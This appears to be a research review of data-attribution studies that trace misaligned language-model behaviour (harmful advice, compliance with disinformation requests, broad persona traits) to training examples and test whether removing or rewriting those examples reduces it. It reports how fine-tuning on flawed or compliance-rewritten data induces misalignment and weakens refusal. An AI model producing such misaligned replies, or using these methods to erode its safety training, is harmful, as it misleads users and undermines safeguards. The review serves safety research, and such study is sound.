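Random removal eliminated half of the finance documents but reduced misalignment by only a quarter, which suggests considerable redundancy. The average drop was about 0.0016 of a percentage point per finance document removed, far too little to detect by removing one document. When the judge selected what to remove, it missed 163 finance documents, yet the retrained model gave no misaligned replies. Those 163 documents were not enough to cause the behaviour among nearly 6,000 harmless conversations, so no single one of them was enough either.

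EK-FAC removed more finance documents than the activation method but left about twice as many misaligned replies. Some finance documents may matter more than others. Rosser and Lee give only one rate per method, so the difference could also be training noise. EK-FAC outperformed random removal by 1.8 points, which is about the sampling error expected from 800 replies per model.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of each training set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy.

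Their method, Concept Influence, changes the behaviour measure in the influence function. Instead of the loss on one harmful reply, it measures how far the model's activations a point along a direction v that represents the trait. The measure is the product v·a, and the rest of the formula stays the same. They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients:

projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

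vector filter = v·a(x, y)

Here x is the question in a training example, y is the reply in the training data, and y′ is the reply the model would have given before fine-tuning. The projection difference therefore excludes any part of the trait the model already had.

In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. However, the filter sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, perhaps because a wrong sum doesn't look evil even if training on it makes the model behave that way.

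Kowal and colleagues mainly compare removing the highest-scoring examples with removing the lowest-scoring ones. This can make a method look more effective than a comparison with random removal would, because the contrast is wider. They also found that training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture. This is strong evidence that those examples can produce the trait, but weaker evidence that they were responsible for it in the original run, because selecting them also left out the harmless examples that had been diluting their effect.

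### When every example gives bad advice

The career-advice dataset that Paulo and colleagues used has no harmless half. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate of misaligned replies only slightly, but removing the least influential 20% raised it from 45% to almost 55%. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant. The examples clearly differ in their effects, but none of the removed groups of 1,180 examples was necessary for the misalignment.

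Results from training on small subsets help to explain this. A random 5% of the dataset (295 examples) misaligned the model slightly more than all 5,900 examples did. The full dataset could be split into 20 sets of that size, and removing one example would leave 19 of them intact. Most of those 19 could probably misalign the model on their own, so it is very unlikely that any single example was necessary.

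The influence scores were still informative. Depending on which 5% the researchers chose, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. They also sorted the dataset into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Compared with training on a random 10%, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential group and about 20 points lower for the least influential. A high score can therefore identify an example that teaches misalignment well, even if the model would have learned it from other examples anyway.

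An example's influence also depends on the model. Influence rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar dataset of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo 3 7B's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering with its own. An investigator can't assume that an example blamed for one model's behaviour had the same effect on another.

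Paulo and colleagues could not convincingly explain why some examples were more influential. A judge model rated how wrong and how overconfident each example was. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by rating had less effect than selecting them by influence.

Masud and Parvez also found signs that overconfidence matters, in an experiment that removed parts of examples. Their dataset contained 6,849 examples of bad medical advice, whose replies totalled 409,330 tokens. They scored each token by how much fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on such advice had raised the token's log-probability. They then trained a smaller Llama model on the same text but ignored the loss on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens, so those tokens stayed in the model's input but it did not learn to produce them.

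Ignoring those tokens cut the rate of misaligned replies from 8.6% to 0.4%, while ignoring a random 40% of tokens left it at 8.0%. A Qwen model gave a similar result, with rates of 4.5% after ordinary training, 0.1% without the top tokens and 6.4% without random ones. In the Llama experiment, few of the top tokens were medical terms, and many were words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

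If the harmful signal lies in a confident tone that runs through the whole dataset, deleting some examples leaves that tone in the rest, whereas ignoring the confident words weakens it in every example. But the evidence for this is preliminary. Masud and Parvez trained each small model only once. The top tokens also tended to be ones the model gave low probability, so ignoring them removed more of the training signal than ignoring random tokens did. In Qwen, the excess of confident words among the top tokens largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for each word's probability.

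### A harmful behaviour nobody planted

Those datasets contained deliberately flawed examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead studied a fault that arose during the ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request also said "no more than 50 words".

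The fault appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt so that it favours the accepted reply over the rejected one. The dataset had 378,000 pairs. To build a probe, the researchers took 150 prompts on which the model had refused before DPO but complied afterwards, and averaged the difference in activations between the refusal and the compliant reply. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected replies matched the probe. In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with an objectionable request and the rejected reply refused.

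After the researchers removed the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest and repeated the DPO stage, the rate of harmful replies to 120 test prompts fell by 63%. This was the largest reduction in a comparison with a judge model, a gradient-based method and random removal. For the smallest removals, the judge and the gradient-based method did better than the probe.

Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in the same 30,000 pairs reduced the rate by 78%. At the start of DPO, a swapped pair pushes the model exactly as hard in the opposite direction, so it makes sense that swapping would have a larger effect than removal. But swapping also made the model slightly worse at school maths, and both swapping and removal made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

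Xiao and Aranguri achieved the largest reduction, 84%, by removing data according to its source. They dropped every pair that included a reply from any of the four most suspect of the 20 language models that had written the replies. This would have removed about 37% of the dataset if all 20 had contributed equally, whereas the top 30,000 pairs made up 8%. The larger reduction therefore doesn't show that source was a better guide than the scores of individual pairs.

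This is the strongest evidence that filtering can reduce a harmful behaviour that nobody deliberately put into the data, but the researchers had to remove thousands of pairs. Removing 30,000 reduced the behaviour by 63%, an average of about 0.002% per pair.

Kowal and colleagues also tested filtering on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. Some of the reduction in the evil score may have come from using less data, since the score tended to rise with the amount of training data.

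### Broad behaviours that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary assistant behaviours. They started with a version of OLMo 3 7B that its developers had not yet fine-tuned as an assistant, and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data. They then studied seven behaviours:

- using bold and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
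- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests

Most of these behaviours are not harmful in themselves, but developers might want to remove harmful traits that are just as broad. For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee scored the training examples with the same four methods as in the finance test, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

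Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, except for refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. Its failure to reduce validation of feelings was particularly surprising, because only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 highest-scoring documents still did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

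After the researchers removed the documents that the probe had linked to ethical frameworks, the model cited those frameworks less often, but probably only because the training run had failed to make it an assistant. Its scores on the other behaviours also matched those of the model before fine-tuning.

Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal still became more common, though bold formatting and validating feelings increased less than before. Refusal appeared once they added the documents that the probe and the judge had linked to it. They also removed the bold markers from the training text, but the model used bold just as often.

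Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The fine-tuning data may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread across nearly all the examples. Alternatively, the model may have learned the behaviours earlier, as part of one or more assistant personas, and fine-tuning may only make it adopt such a persona more consistently. They favour the second explanation, partly because an earlier training stage included assistant-style conversations.

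A calculation shows how this could happen. By Rosser and Lee's measure, the model gave usable assistant answers 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards. If 60% of its usable answers presented both sides of a question, both before and after fine-tuning, and its other answers never did, the share of all answers presenting both sides would rise from about 9% to 29%, even though no example had taught the model to do so. Any example that made the model a more consistent assistant, including a coding problem, would contribute to this rise. Removing the examples that present both sides would then have no more effect than removing others that improved its consistency equally.

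To test the second explanation, the researchers started again from a version of OLMo 3 that had skipped the earlier stage with assistant-style data. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as this explanation predicts. It still worked less well than they had expected.

In response to an objection from a reader of the post, the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. Another reader tried a quick replication and found that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of it. The model in that replication used bold 69% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, though the questions may have differed. A third reader suggested that cues for a persona might be spread throughout the text in forms that people can't recognise, which would combine the two explanations.

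The experiment's small scale is another limitation. The published OLMo 3 model gives usable assistant answers 98% of the time, twice as often as Rosser and Lee's version, so filtering might work differently in a full training run.

Vetter and colleagues provide other evidence that fine-tuning can amplify traits a model already has. They identified features (directions in a model's activations) that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened one such feature in a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on good advice. This made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the three other models, strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

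Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did. The format or wording of an example can therefore matter as much as its subject, which may be one reason scores based on content can mislead. The researchers did not remove any documents from pretraining, so they can't say whether the models needed those documents to develop the traits.

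### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether editing influential examples is more useful than deleting them. They fine-tuned four open models of one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to estimate which 1,600 examples most supported a behaviour and which 1,600 most opposed it. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight in training, or kept its questions and rewrote its replies. They also made the same changes to random groups, and used the same data order in every run.

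The researchers mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples had much larger effects. OLMo2-7B originally abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. Replacing replies with abstentions raised this to 50% when the examples were chosen at random, 60% when they were estimated to support abstention and 63% when they were estimated to oppose it. In tests on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples, the effect of rewriting generally grew with the number of examples, but the effect of deletion did not.

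They also studied refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the model scored 0.841 before any changes, where a higher score is safer. Changing 1,600 examples gave these scores:

| Change | Estimated to support refusal | Estimated to oppose refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
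| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the influence estimates were right, deleting the examples that support refusal would lower the score, and deleting those that oppose it would raise it. Instead, both deletions lowered the score by the same small amount, and random deletion lowered it more. Doubling the weights of either influence-selected group moved the score in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Differences this small could easily be training noise.

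Rewriting the replies to be compliant had a much larger effect, particularly for the examples that supported refusal. But even rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.631, so much of the effect came from adding 1,600 compliant replies, drawn from only 20 templates. On WildJailbreak, another test with harmful requests, the same rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346 for random examples and to 0.334 for those supporting refusal. Choosing examples by influence therefore made almost no difference on that test.

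Rewriting an example can work where deleting it fails, because rewriting adds something new to the training set. In the chatbot with six harmful examples near the prompt, deleting one of the five voters left the vote at 5–0. Rewriting that voter as harmless keeps it among the five and changes the vote to 4–1.

An example can even be a good place to intervene when it had no part in causing the behaviour. In the learner with 500 harmful examples out of 10,000, rewriting a harmless example as harmful raises the behaviour measure by 0.00008, which is 20 times the effect of deleting it. When an investigator rewrites an example instead of deleting it, the influence function also subtracts the gradient of the new version:

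effect of rewriting ≈ (1/n) · ∇mᵀH⁻¹[∇ℓ(old) − ∇ℓ(new)]

Here "old" is the example with its original reply and "new" is the same example with the rewritten reply. The new reply can have a lot of influence even if the old one has almost none. A strong effect from rewriting therefore shows what a model could learn from the question with a different answer, but not whether the original example caused the behaviour. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that the examples with the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

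### Does success depend on how concentrated the responsible data are?

These results suggest that filtering works best when a distinct part of the dataset is responsible for the behaviour:

| Study and behaviour | Examples removed | Likely source of the behaviour | Targeted removal compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser and Lee: misalignment from financial advice | 6,000 of 12,000 | A known half of the data | Much better with the probe or judge, little better with EK-FAC |
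| Xiao and Aranguri: harmful compliance | 30,000 of 378,000 | Pairs that reward compliance | Better |
| Rosser and Lee: refusal | 2,500 or 6,250 of 25,000 | Examples of refusal | Better |
| Paulo and colleagues: misalignment from career advice | 1,180 of 5,900 | All of the data, to varying degrees | Slightly better |
| Rosser and Lee: other assistant behaviours | 2,500 or 6,250 of 25,000 | Most of the data, or earlier training | Generally no better |
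| Luo and colleagues: abstention and refusal | 1,600 of 64,000 | Unclear | No consistent advantage |

The quality of the scores could explain part of this pattern. In the finance test, the source was the same for every method, yet the misalignment rate after removal ranged from 0% to 12%. Scoring might also explain why Rosser and Lee could reduce refusal by filtering but Luo and colleagues could not. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which had barely beaten random removal in the finance test, and they deleted only 2.5% of the data. Rosser and Lee succeeded with the probe and the judge, and removed at least 10%.

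Models trained only on coding problems still developed most of the assistant behaviours, which poor scoring can't easily explain. Hardly any of those examples would have been about politics or users' feelings, so even a perfect search for such content would have found little to remove. This result fits both of Rosser and Lee's explanations, since coding examples could carry faint signals or bring out a persona the model already had.

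Calling the responsible data concentrated just because filtering worked would also be circular. The researchers knew the source in advance only when they had mixed harmful and harmless data themselves. A better test would start with a model that doesn't show the behaviour and add the same amount of harmful text in two ways, in a few separate documents or spread thinly across the whole dataset. The researchers could then remove exactly the text they had added, without a scoring method, and see whether concentration alone makes the behaviour easier to remove.
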